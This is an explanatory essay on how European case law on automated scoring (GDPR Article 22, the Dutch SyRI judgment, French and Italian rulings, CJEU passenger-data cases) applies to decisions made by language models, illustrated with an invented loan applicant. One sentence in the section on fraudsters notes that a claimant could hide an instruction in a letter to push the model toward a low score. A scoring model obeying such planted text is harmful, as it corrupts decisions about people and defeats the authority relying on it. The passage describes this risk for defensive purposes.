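# What European rulings on automated scoring and profiling demand of decisions made by language models

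## How a language model can decide about a person, and which European law applies

Automated scoring means using software to rate people, for instance by how likely they are to repay a loan, commit benefit fraud or pose a risk on a flight. Lenders, welfare offices, border police and online platforms in Europe all do it. Since 2017, judges have worked out, case by case, how much explanation, human attention and accuracy these organisations owe the people they score. The systems in those cases were mostly statistical models and sets of rules. None of the leading rulings appears to concern a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude.

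That gap matters less because the main statute, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies whatever technology is used. It has applied since May 2018, and its preamble says that protection should be "technologically neutral". A lender that replaces its old scoring formula with a language model therefore keeps all its old duties. It is harder to say whether the lender can still perform them, because that depends on how the model produces a score.

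### How a language model produces a score

An invented applicant, Anna, asks a lender for a loan. She earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 in rent and has held her job for two years. She has missed two payments, and she encloses a letter with her application. The lender puts all of this into a prompt (the text a language model starts from) with an instruction to rate her creditworthiness from 0 to 100 and give reasons. The model returns a score of 55 and a paragraph of reasons. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 60, so Anna gets no loan.

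Between prompt and score, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In many systems "55" is a single token. The model itself is a very long calculation that combines these numbers with billions of others, called weights. At the end it yields one raw value for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the raw values into probabilities:

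p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the raw value for token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. It takes a few hundred repetitions to produce a score and a paragraph of text.

The random draw can decide whether Anna gets the loan. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives "55" a probability of 40% as her score, "58" 25%, "62" 20% and "50" 15%. Then one run in five gives her 62, and the loan. Halving the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token, and her chance falls to about 14%. Near zero, the software picks 55 every time. These figures are invented, but temperature does work this way. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before the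 answer. The score then depends on the trace as well, so random draws made while writing the trace can also change the score.

Nobody wrote the rule that links Anna's circumstances to 55. With a traditional scorecard, someone at the bank can point to the line that deducts, say, ten points for each missed payment. A language model has no such line. Its developers start with random weights and use a training program to adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts human text well. They then train it further towards answers that earn good ratings. No developer chose how many points to deduct for two missed payments, and no single weight contains that figure. The lender wrote only the instruction and the threshold.

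The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model scores Anna and the next applicant with the same weights unless someone installs a new version in between. The model generates the paragraph of reasons token by token, the same way it generates the score, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe what produced Anna's 55.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

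European legislators were already worried about decisions like Anna's in the 1970s. The French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of a law that France enacted in January 1978. Its Article 2 barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. The rule for courts was stricter, and a judge could not base a decision on such a profile at all. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated processing whose results were used against them.

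Few countries followed France's example. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) traces Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive to those French provisions. Article 15 required every member state to grant people a right not to be subject to significant decisions of this sort. The European Commission gave two reasons for the right in its drafts. The first was that when an institution judges a person only by a "data shadow", that person loses any influence over the outcome. The second was that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so the official who receives it may rely on it too much. Researchers now call this tendency automation bias.

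The directive also gave people a right to know the logic involved in such decisions. Bygrave reasoned that an organisation can only pass on the logic if it understands it, so it has to keep documentation showing at least which categories of data the system uses and what role each of them plays. That requirement is harder to meet now than it was in 2000. A page is enough for a scorecard. Anna's lender can easily document what went into the prompt, but the role that her rent or her letter played in the 55 is harder to document.

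The GDPR replaced the directive and applies directly in every member state because it is a regulation. It does not cover policing and criminal justice, which have a separate directive. Member states agreed a negotiating position on upcoming changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the other EU institutions came next, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the 2016 wording still applies.

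Under that wording, the lender is the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and therefore carries the legal duties. A company that only runs the model on the lender's instructions is a processor. Rating Anna is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

### Article 22, step by step

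Article 22(1) gives Anna a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. As the CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, points out, all three of the article's conditions must be met. If one is not met, Article 22 does not apply and only the GDPR's general rules remain.

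There must be a decision, and the refusal of Anna's loan is plainly one. If her score of 55 came from an outside scoring company, it would be less clear who had decided. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that problem in *SCHUFA* (December 2023), where it ruled on when a score already counts as the decision. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information said the ruling was also "of ground-breaking importance for AI-based decisions".

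Article 22 applies only if the decision rests solely on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the national data protection authorities then sat, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a controller cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is therefore still solely automated if a clerk types "refused" under every score below 60. It is no longer solely automated if the clerk reads Anna's letter, weighs it against her rent and is free to lend to her at 55.

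The effect must be legal or similarly significant. Losing a housing benefit or being turned away at a border is a legal effect. As an example of a similarly significant effect, Recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble, gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application", which is almost exactly Anna's case. The Article 29 Working Party adds decisions on jobs, health services and university places. An ordinary fashion advert usually doesn't have such an effect, but the Working Party thought that repeated adverts for high-interest loans might, if they were aimed at someone already in financial trouble.

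Banks and regulators disagreed at first about what follows when all three conditions hold. The regulators read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects Anna whether or not she does anything. The European Banking Federation wanted it to remain a right that people invoke. Its *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) argues that human decisions are often biased too, and that the rules should not block automated ones that are fairer and more accurate. The word "right" in Article 22 supports the banks' reading. But Recital 71 lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which makes little sense unless the law otherwise forbids them. A right that Anna must invoke also gives her little protection if she does not know that software refused her. The Court of Justice adopted the prohibition reading in *SCHUFA*.

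So the lender needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2):

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A lender would probably rely on the contract exception, which is narrower than it looks. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift them, but not that automation is necessary where a less intrusive method would work just as well. A lender with a few dozen applications a week would struggle to meet that test, even if the model saved a lot of time. Consent is also hard to rely on, because it must be informed and freely given, and Anna may have nowhere else to borrow.

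A lender that relies on an exception must still provide safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) guarantees Anna at least human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the human reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that Anna supplies. Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", which the text of Article 22 does not contain. This omission led to years of argument, because a recital guides how a law is read but does not create duties by itself.

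Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, which covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. It forbids basing an automated decision on such data, even under one of the three exceptions, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

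An application form can leave out questions about health, but Anna's letter may give the lender that information anyway. If she writes that she missed the two payments while she was in hospital, this is in the prompt and may well affect the score. She doesn't have to state a trait for it to count as sensitive data. The Article 29 Working Party includes inferred traits too, and cites a study that combined Facebook "likes" with a little survey data and correctly predicted male users' sexual orientation 88% of the time and users' ethnic origin 95% of the time. Free text gives a language model far more information than a list of likes.

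### What Anna can find out, and what she can correct

Articles 13, 14 and 15 set out what the lender must tell Anna and when. If the lender collects data from Anna herself, Article 13 requires it to inform her at that moment. If the data comes from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau, Article 14 gives the lender a month at most. Article 15 lets her ask at any time, and the lender normally has one month to answer. For decisions under Article 22, all three articles require the lender to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for her. Article 12 requires all of this to be in clear and plain language.

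The Article 29 Working Party takes the view that a controller can give "meaningful" information without handing over the algorithm, but cannot use complexity or trade secrecy as an excuse for saying nothing. In its example of a refused loan, the lender names the main characteristics behind the decision, such as details from the application form, past arrears and public insolvency records, and says where each came from and why it is relevant. A lender that relies on someone else's score must still be able to explain it.

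Under the guidelines, Anna should be able to understand "the reasons for the decision", but on their reading Article 15 entitles her only to general information, namely the factors the system considers and their weight "on an aggregate level". With a scorecard, this information is nearly the same as the reasons, since anyone who has the general weights can work out Anna's result. With a language model, a general description of what tends to raise the model's scores will not explain why she got 55, and the lender would have to run experiments to find even the general weights. The Court of Justice addressed the right to an explanation of an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet* (February 2025).

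Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, and Article 5(2) makes it responsible for showing that it complies. If Anna missed one payment and the file shows two, Article 16 gives her the right to have the file corrected.

It is less clear whether the 55 itself can be inaccurate. The Article 29 Working Party extends the right to correction to outputs as well as inputs, and asks controllers to consider accuracy at every stage, from collecting data to applying a profile. But it also gives the example of a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily wrong if the patient never falls ill, because it only stated a likelihood. By the same logic, Anna cannot show that her score was inaccurate merely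 by repaying a loan from another lender. She would have to challenge the method. She could rely on Recital 71, which calls on controllers to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. But she can hardly test any of that from her own score, because doing so requires the results of many applicants.

### Which court decides what

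Anna would sue in a national court, which finds the facts and decides the dispute. If the outcome depends on what the GDPR means, that court can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and a court of last instance must do so. The Court of Justice answers with a preliminary ruling, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it. The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg and more member countries than the EU. The Convention contains no rule on automated decisions, but national judges can test a government's scoring system against Article 8, which protects private life.

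Sources differ on whom a preliminary ruling binds. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes its rulings as "similarly binding" on other national courts facing a similar issue. The European Parliament's research briefing *Preliminary reference procedure* states that a ruling strictly binds only the courts dealing with that one case, but has authority like that of a national supreme court. The Copenhagen law professor Morten Broberg attributes the narrow view to some early observers. This disagreement matters little to a lender. If a ruling on an Austrian credit score fits Anna's case, a judge in Lisbon or Dublin will be expected to take it into account, even though the software behind her 55 works quite differently.

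## 2018 to 2020: national courts reject systems that outsiders cannot check

In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a government scoring system, breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. Dutch authorities used SyRI to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud, evading tax or breaking labour law. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes in detail how the system worked, even though the judges never saw its risk model.

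### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI grew out of earlier data-matching projects. In one, called Waterproof, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Legislation gave SyRI its own legal basis from 2014. Public bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the immigration service could then form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, benefits, pensions, education and past fines. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

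A project ran in four steps:

1. A processing agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Its software compared the coded records with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator a record matched, and more points for rarer indicators. Any record above a fixed cut-off became a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided which people were worth investigating.
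4. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each of those people and could keep it in a register for two years.

The law required a notice in the Government Gazette when a SyRI project started, but nobody had to tell the people concerned individually. Anyone could ask whether the register contained a report on them. A resident who did not read the Gazette would learn of SyRI only if an investigation followed.

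### What the judges could not verify

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. During the case the state said the model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point, and called it a "simple decision tree". The court also had a few examples of indicators, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. The state withheld the actual indicators and the model, and did not say which data it had used in particular projects. It said its inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check that either.

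The judgment does not support summaries that call SyRI a machine-learning system. The confusion began with the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and had associated SyRI with deep learning, the technique that also underlies language models. The cabinet replied that SyRI neither used deep learning nor taught itself anything. The court could not verify this, but it assumed that SyRI used no deep learning at the time. It objected that the law would have allowed deep learning, because the legal definition of a risk model was wide enough to cover it and officials could adjust the model after each project without outsiders knowing what they had changed.

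The law behind SyRI failed because nobody outside the government could inspect the system, not because the software was complex. SyRI may well have been a list of points short enough to print on a page or two.

### Why the law failed the fair balance test

Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between the public interest and the harm to the people affected.

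The court accepted the state's argument that fighting fraud was a pressing need, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The court ruled against the state because the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The law did not indicate which facts could justify suspecting someone, so the court found it hard to see how a person could defend themselves against a risk report. It was equally hard to see how people whom SyRI had cleared could check that officials had handled their data properly. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider this unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that the model would discriminate by linking fraud to low income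 or an immigrant background. Without seeing the model, the court could not tell whether anything prevented this.

The human analysts were not a sufficient safeguard, because their method of choosing among the hits was also secret. No independent body examined a whole project beforehand. Each participant judged whether its own files were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

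To reach this result, the court read the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation into Article 8. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) criticise that step in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* because the Convention and EU law are separate legal orders and the court could have applied the GDPR directly. They also doubt that other courts would necessarily follow. The court's reasoning is persuasive on its own terms, but it comes from a court of first instance.

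### What the judgment left open

The claimants had also argued that a risk report was itself a prohibited automated decision under Article 22. State Secretary Tamara van Ark had told parliament that it was not, because officials had to investigate and hear the person before taking any decision with legal consequences. The court held that a risk report has a "similarly significant" effect on a person, even if no investigation follows, but it did not decide whether the rest of Article 22 applied. The SyRI judgment therefore did not establish that risk scores breach Article 22.

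The court did not forbid risk profiling in general. It also refused to order the state to hand over the models from two projects, pointing to a separate administrative procedure for such requests, so the claimants won their case against the law without seeing how SyRI scored anyone.

The state did not appeal. Van Ark told parliament that one reason was that SyRI had not proved efficient and effective (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). The government could trace no investigations that had followed from SyRI's reports in one project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, according to an answer to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2020). Van Ark still wanted a new instrument with better safeguards. By 2021 the Dutch Senate was considering a broader data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI".

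### Would openness help fraudsters?

The state justified its secrecy by arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. This is a serious argument, but it is stronger for some indicators than for others. A claimant who knows that officials look at water consumption can leave a tap running, but one with undeclared savings can do much less about an account the tax administration already has on file.

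The court did not reject the state's argument for secrecy, but it called the secrecy a deliberate choice. The state could not withhold the model from the judges and then expect them to accept that it was sound. The court still left room for secrecy, because it required the law to provide insight into the indicators and the model "or at least" further legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it. An obvious safeguard would be confidential inspection by an independent body, which would reveal nothing to fraudsters. SyRI had only general supervision by the data protection authority, after the fact.

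Appelman and colleagues are uneasy that the court did not decide whether the law was clear and foreseeable enough. In their view, this omission gave secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that a government can repair with safeguards.

French law is stricter. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution, had examined the same conflict in June 2018, in its decision 2018-765 DC. A new law allowed public authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Conseil upheld it only because of the conditions attached. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, disclose the algorithm's main characteristics. If disclosure would harm a secret or interest that French law protects, the authority may withhold them, but an official must then take part in the decision.

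### The French limit on algorithms that rewrite their rules

The challengers in the French case were particularly worried about self-learning algorithms. They argued that if software can revise the rules it applies, the administration no longer knows the rules behind its own decisions. The Conseil answered that the law permitted only decisions made under rules and criteria that the controller had set in advance. The controller must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can give the person a detailed and intelligible explanation of how the algorithm processed their case. The Conseil therefore concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

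An authority can still use machine learning if it trains and checks the model, then freezes it before use. The Court of Justice later made a similar distinction for air passenger screening.

The French safeguards have a gap, however, because the strictest apply only when the algorithm decides alone. An authority that has an official approve each result can call the decision "partially automated". The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), reports that doubts persist about how much humans really contribute to such decisions and about the explanations people receive. Some complaints it received concerned Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places.

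### Two Italian cases about teachers

The Italian dispute concerned the results of an algorithm that had already run. Under a national recruitment plan in 2015, software assigned newly hired teachers to schools across the country. It sent some of them hundreds of kilometres from home, to types of school where they had never taught. A few weeks later, teachers who ranked below them got posts in their own provinces, and nobody could explain why.

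The Consiglio di Stato (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019, in judgment 2270. It thought authorities should be encouraged to let software take the final decision in repetitive procedures with objective data and no room for discretion, because software is fast and does not favour anyone through negligence or malice. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, subject to the ordinary duties of public administration.

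The authority must therefore make the algorithm knowable "in all aspects", which for the court meant who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Judges must be able to review everything, from how the software was built and the data entered to whether the rule itself is reasonable.

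The ministry could not meet that standard. The court held that the procedure was invalid because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. The results also appeared to conflict with the statute, which required the ministry to work through each teacher's preferences in order.

In December, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) ruled in judgment 8472 on a 2016 round of teacher transfers, again run by an algorithm that the teachers did not know and that had malfunctioned. This time the court also drew on European data protection law.

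The three courts relied on different legal grounds, but all wanted decisions that someone outside the authority could check. The French and Italian courts required an explanation that the affected person could follow, while the Dutch court might have accepted less openness if the law had supplied other safeguards.

### A language model behind a supplier's interface

Suppose that Anna, who was refused her loan, claims housing benefit. Her municipality sends her file to a language model on a supplier's computers and instructs it to rate the risk of fraud from 0 to 100. The municipality investigates everyone who scores above 70.

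The municipality could disclose the prompt, the threshold and the file, along with the model's version and temperature, which it should know. Publishing these would go further than the Dutch state did with SyRI. The municipality probably could not publish the weights or the training data, because the supplier keeps them. The supplier may also add instructions that customers never see. A municipality could avoid some of these limits by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. Outside experts could then test an identical copy, but they still could not tell by inspecting its billions of weights how a missing payslip affects Anna's score.

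If the Dutch state had published SyRI's indicators, points and cut-off, a resident could have worked out exactly why the software flagged them. Publishing a language model's prompt would not make this possible, because the prompt records only what the municipality asked for. Even if the prompt instructs the model to ignore nationality, the model may still give different scores to two files that are identical except that one has a Dutch name and the other a Moroccan one.

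The municipality can test the model for discrimination without access to its weights. It can change only the name in a thousand files and compare the scores. It can also run the model on old cases where investigators already know the answer, count how many innocent people it flags, and break the figures down by district. The court in The Hague wanted this kind of information about SyRI and could not get it. Such results may be more informative about discrimination than a list of indicators.

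Published prompts and test results might therefore be enough under the Dutch judgment if someone independent can repeat the tests. If the municipality only reports that its tests went well, the judges cannot verify the claim, just as they could not verify SyRI's validation. Anna would also need to be told that the model had flagged her, and an independent body would have to review the project before it started. This is a prediction, since the court never specified which safeguards would suffice. But researchers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also think a court might approve a system like SyRI if the government made it more transparent.

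The argument about fraudsters is stronger for language models than it was for SyRI, because claimants write part of what the model reads. Someone who knows the prompt can draft a letter to suit it, or hide an instruction in the letter to give a low score. A municipality would have good reason to show the prompt's exact wording only to an inspector and the court, and to publish the criteria and test results. The Dutch judgment seems to allow this.

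The French and Italian rulings are harder to satisfy if the model decides alone, for instance by stopping Anna's benefit. The French decision requires the authority to explain how it handled her case, and test results show only how the model treats a thousand claimants. The Italian court wanted a rule that settles every possible case in advance and leaves the software no discretion. A model that decides how much weight Anna's letter deserves is using discretion that the court reserved for the people who design the rule. Under these rulings, publishing the prompt and the tests would not make such a decision lawful.

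The French limit on self-revising algorithms creates a more practical problem when a supplier can replace the model behind the interface, sometimes under the same product name. The municipality's published tests then describe software it no longer uses. Strictly speaking, the algorithm has not revised itself, since the supplier's staff changed it, but the municipality has still lost control of the changes. It would need a contract that fixes the version, gives it time to test any replacement, and keeps the old version available for as long as Anna can appeal.

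## 2017 to 2023: passenger screening and the limit on self-learning systems

In June 2022, in a case about air passengers, the Court of Justice set an EU-wide limit similar to the French one on algorithms that revise their own rules. The ruling built on two earlier cases in which the court had worked out when a state may use software to analyse data about millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

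### Reliable models and a second look by a person

In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2017), examined a draft agreement between the EU and Canada. Under the agreement, Canada would receive passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. Canadian software would compare the records with databases and with "pre-established models and criteria" to find travellers who might be terrorists or serious criminals.

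The software would analyse unverified data, so some of its results were bound to be wrong, as the French government and the European Commission conceded at the hearing. The Court therefore required the models and criteria to be "specific and reliable", so that they would pick out people who might be under reasonable suspicion. They also had to be non-discriminatory. A person had to re-examine every positive result before Canada took any measure against a passenger. The EU and Canada would also have to jointly check that the models stayed reliable and up to date.

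*La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020) concerned a French law that could require telecoms operators to run software over their customers' data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court repeated its demands for reliable models and individual re-examination, and limited when a state may use such software. The German Bundestag's research briefing *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021) lists the conditions. The state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, a court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and the analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary. The briefing concludes that the permanent risk of crime should not justify continuous analysis of everyone's communications.

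### How European states screen air passengers

The Court was more permissive about air travel. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send booking data, including names, routes, and contact, payment and baggage details, to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the EU and other countries. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

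The units screen every passenger in two stages, as *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) explains. In the first stage, software compares each booking with databases that help find people the police already want. It also checks the booking against pre-determined criteria, which are screening rules fixed before use and meant to find people the police do not yet know about. These criteria may include a credit card that traffickers have used, an oddly inconvenient route, or baggage that does not fit the trip. In the second stage, an official reviews each hit and decides whether to pass it to the police.

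In *Ligue des droits humains*, formally the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the judges upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it as imposing strict limits. The software may compare bookings only with databases of wanted people and objects. States may continuously screen flights into and out of the EU, but they may screen all flights within the EU only in response to a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must limit screening within the EU to particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

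### Five wrong matches out of six

The Court relied on a Commission document about the error rate in 2018 and 2019. Individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, was therefore at most about 17%. This figure combines database hits and criteria hits, so it does not show how well the criteria worked by themselves. A correct match means only that an official confirmed the hit on review, not that the passenger had committed a crime.

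In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise the Court for not addressing why so many matches are wrong. Terrorists and serious criminals are so rare among passengers that even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people. If one passenger in 100,000 is a serious offender, 10 million passengers include 100 offenders. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people, so about 99% of its matches would be wrong. To reduce that share to five in six, it would have to flag no more than about one innocent passenger in 22,000.

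These numbers are invented, but offenders may well be that rare. In its written observations on the Canadian agreement, the Commission told the Court that Canada's use of passenger data had led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in the year to March 2015, or about one arrest per 157,000 travellers.

The Court accepted that errors limit the system's usefulness, but not that they make it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the human check that follows, and it set no maximum error rate.

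### Why officials must fix the criteria in advance

The directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court read that word as ruling out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights.

In paragraph 195, the court added that the way AI works might make it impossible to find out why a program flagged a passenger. The official's review could then become pointless. The passenger could also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because it is hard to prove that a match was discriminatory without knowing what caused it.

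An official may be able to review a database hit without knowing why the software flagged the booking, by comparing the passenger's details with those of the wanted person. This works less well for a criteria hit. Suppose Anna flies from Istanbul to Brussels on a one-way ticket she bought in cash the day before, and a program rates her risk at 82 out of 100. The official does not know whether to look into her route, her payment or her baggage. Nothing in the booking proves she is innocent, so the official will probably either trust the score or clear nearly everyone. The Court's worry about opacity is therefore justified for screening that looks for unknown suspects.

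Under the directive, the criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or belief, trade union membership, health, sexual life or sexual orientation. The Court also read this ban broadly to include indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Thönnes and Vavoula give the example of an address, which can stand in for religion or ethnic origin.

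Officials can instead use criteria based on what people do when preparing for and taking a flight. These must include exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. In Anna's case, travelling with two small children might be exonerating. The unit must also review its criteria regularly to reduce the number of false positives.

It is hard to check whether a unit complies with the ban on indirect discrimination. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* faults the Court for overlooking such practical difficulties. The directive requires units to delete data that reveal a passenger's religion or ethnic origin, so a unit may lack the figures needed to notice that its criteria mostly flag one group.

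### What the official, the passenger and the judge may see

The Court described the human review in much more detail than it had in 2017. Each unit needs clear and objective review criteria, so that its officials can check whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated screening was discriminatory. The unit must document both the screening and the review. It may not pass on a hit if no reasonable suspicion remains after the review. If the official's result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to the official's.

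The Court left it to member states to write the review criteria. In *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), Thönnes found no such criteria in the judgment and doubted that any could make up for so many false matches. Thönnes and Vavoula cite studies suggesting that reviewers more readily accept a machine's result when it fits their prejudices.

The Court held that the authorities need not show Anna the screening criteria during the administrative procedure, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must Anna unless state security is at stake. The unit's data protection officer must also have access to the criteria, and the national supervisory authority may include them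 in its audits. Under similar rules, the judges in The Hague would have seen SyRI's indicators.

A general description of the program may not be enough for Anna. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, points out that the Court based Anna's right to understand the system on an earlier ruling about people refused visas. Kuşkonmaz infers that the authorities must also explain how the system reached its result in the particular case.

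### Did the Court ban machine learning?

Kuşkonmaz reads paragraphs 194 and 195 together as a "de facto ban" on machine learning to the extent that it deprives people of an effective remedy. On this view, choosing a model's inputs in advance does not make the rules it learns from them pre-determined. A system that looks for unknown patterns will also tend to keep taking in new data and updating its rules. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, likewise announced in the press release *Court ruling on passenger data* that "black box" machine learning may not be used to assign risk values to passengers.

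Thönnes had already argued, two days after the judgment, that strictly speaking the Court banned only some kinds of machine learning. The Court objected to systems that can change their criteria without human review, and to systems too opaque for people to challenge their results. Thönnes joins these two conditions with "and/or" because the judgment leaves open whether a system must meet both for the ban to apply.

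That choice determines whether an authority may use an opaque frozen model. If both conditions are necessary, the authority may train a model, check it, freeze it and use it, however opaque it is. The wording favours this reading, because the Court introduced its remarks on opacity with "such technology", meaning the self-learning systems it had just described.

If opacity alone is enough, freezing the model does not help, since a frozen model is no easier to understand than one that is still learning. This reading fits the Court's reasons better than its wording. It also fits the opinion on which the Court based both paragraphs, written by the Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports the adviser's view that human review is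 effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced a match.

The wording of paragraph 194 is hard to dispute, and it concerns change in the model. But a frozen model that passes this test must still let the official check for discrimination, Anna understand the result and the judge examine how the program works. These duties apply to every screening system, so an opaque model may fail to meet them even if paragraph 195 does not exclude it.

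Software may still be able to help write the criteria, since the judgment does not clearly forbid it. Before the ruling, Thönnes (2021) noted that researchers and policy papers expected pre-determined criteria to come from self-learning algorithms. If a program suggests flagging one-way tickets bought in cash within a day of departure, and officials examine and adopt that rule, the result is a fixed rule that anyone can read.

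### Is a language model "self-learning"?

Suppose the passenger information unit gives Anna's booking to a language model and asks for a risk score. The table shows how each reading of the judgment would apply to three versions of the system.

| Version of the system | If the Court banned machine learning | If it banned only systems that change themselves | If it also banned systems too opaque to challenge |
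|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful unless someone can show why it flagged Anna |
| Supplier updates it silently | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful, and harder to investigate afterwards |
| Keeps a memory of past cases | Unlawful | Unlawful unless an official approves each new entry | Unlawful unless someone can show why it flagged Anna |

The model with fixed weights is not self-learning in the sense of paragraph 194, because it is no longer learning by the time the unit uses it. The same booking always gives the same probabilities, and only the random draw varies. One could object that the model changes its criteria from one passenger to the next, because the effect of a cash payment depends on everything else in the booking. But in many ordinary formulas, too, the effect of one input depends on the others.

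It is less clear whether such a model applies pre-determined criteria. The directive requires the unit to set them in cooperation with the police. The unit can write in the prompt that cash payments and one-way tickets are suspicious and that travelling with children is not. But the model's training determines how much each factor counts, and neither the unit nor the police chose that. A judge who takes "pre-determined" literally could reject the model for this reason alone, even though the model stays fixed.

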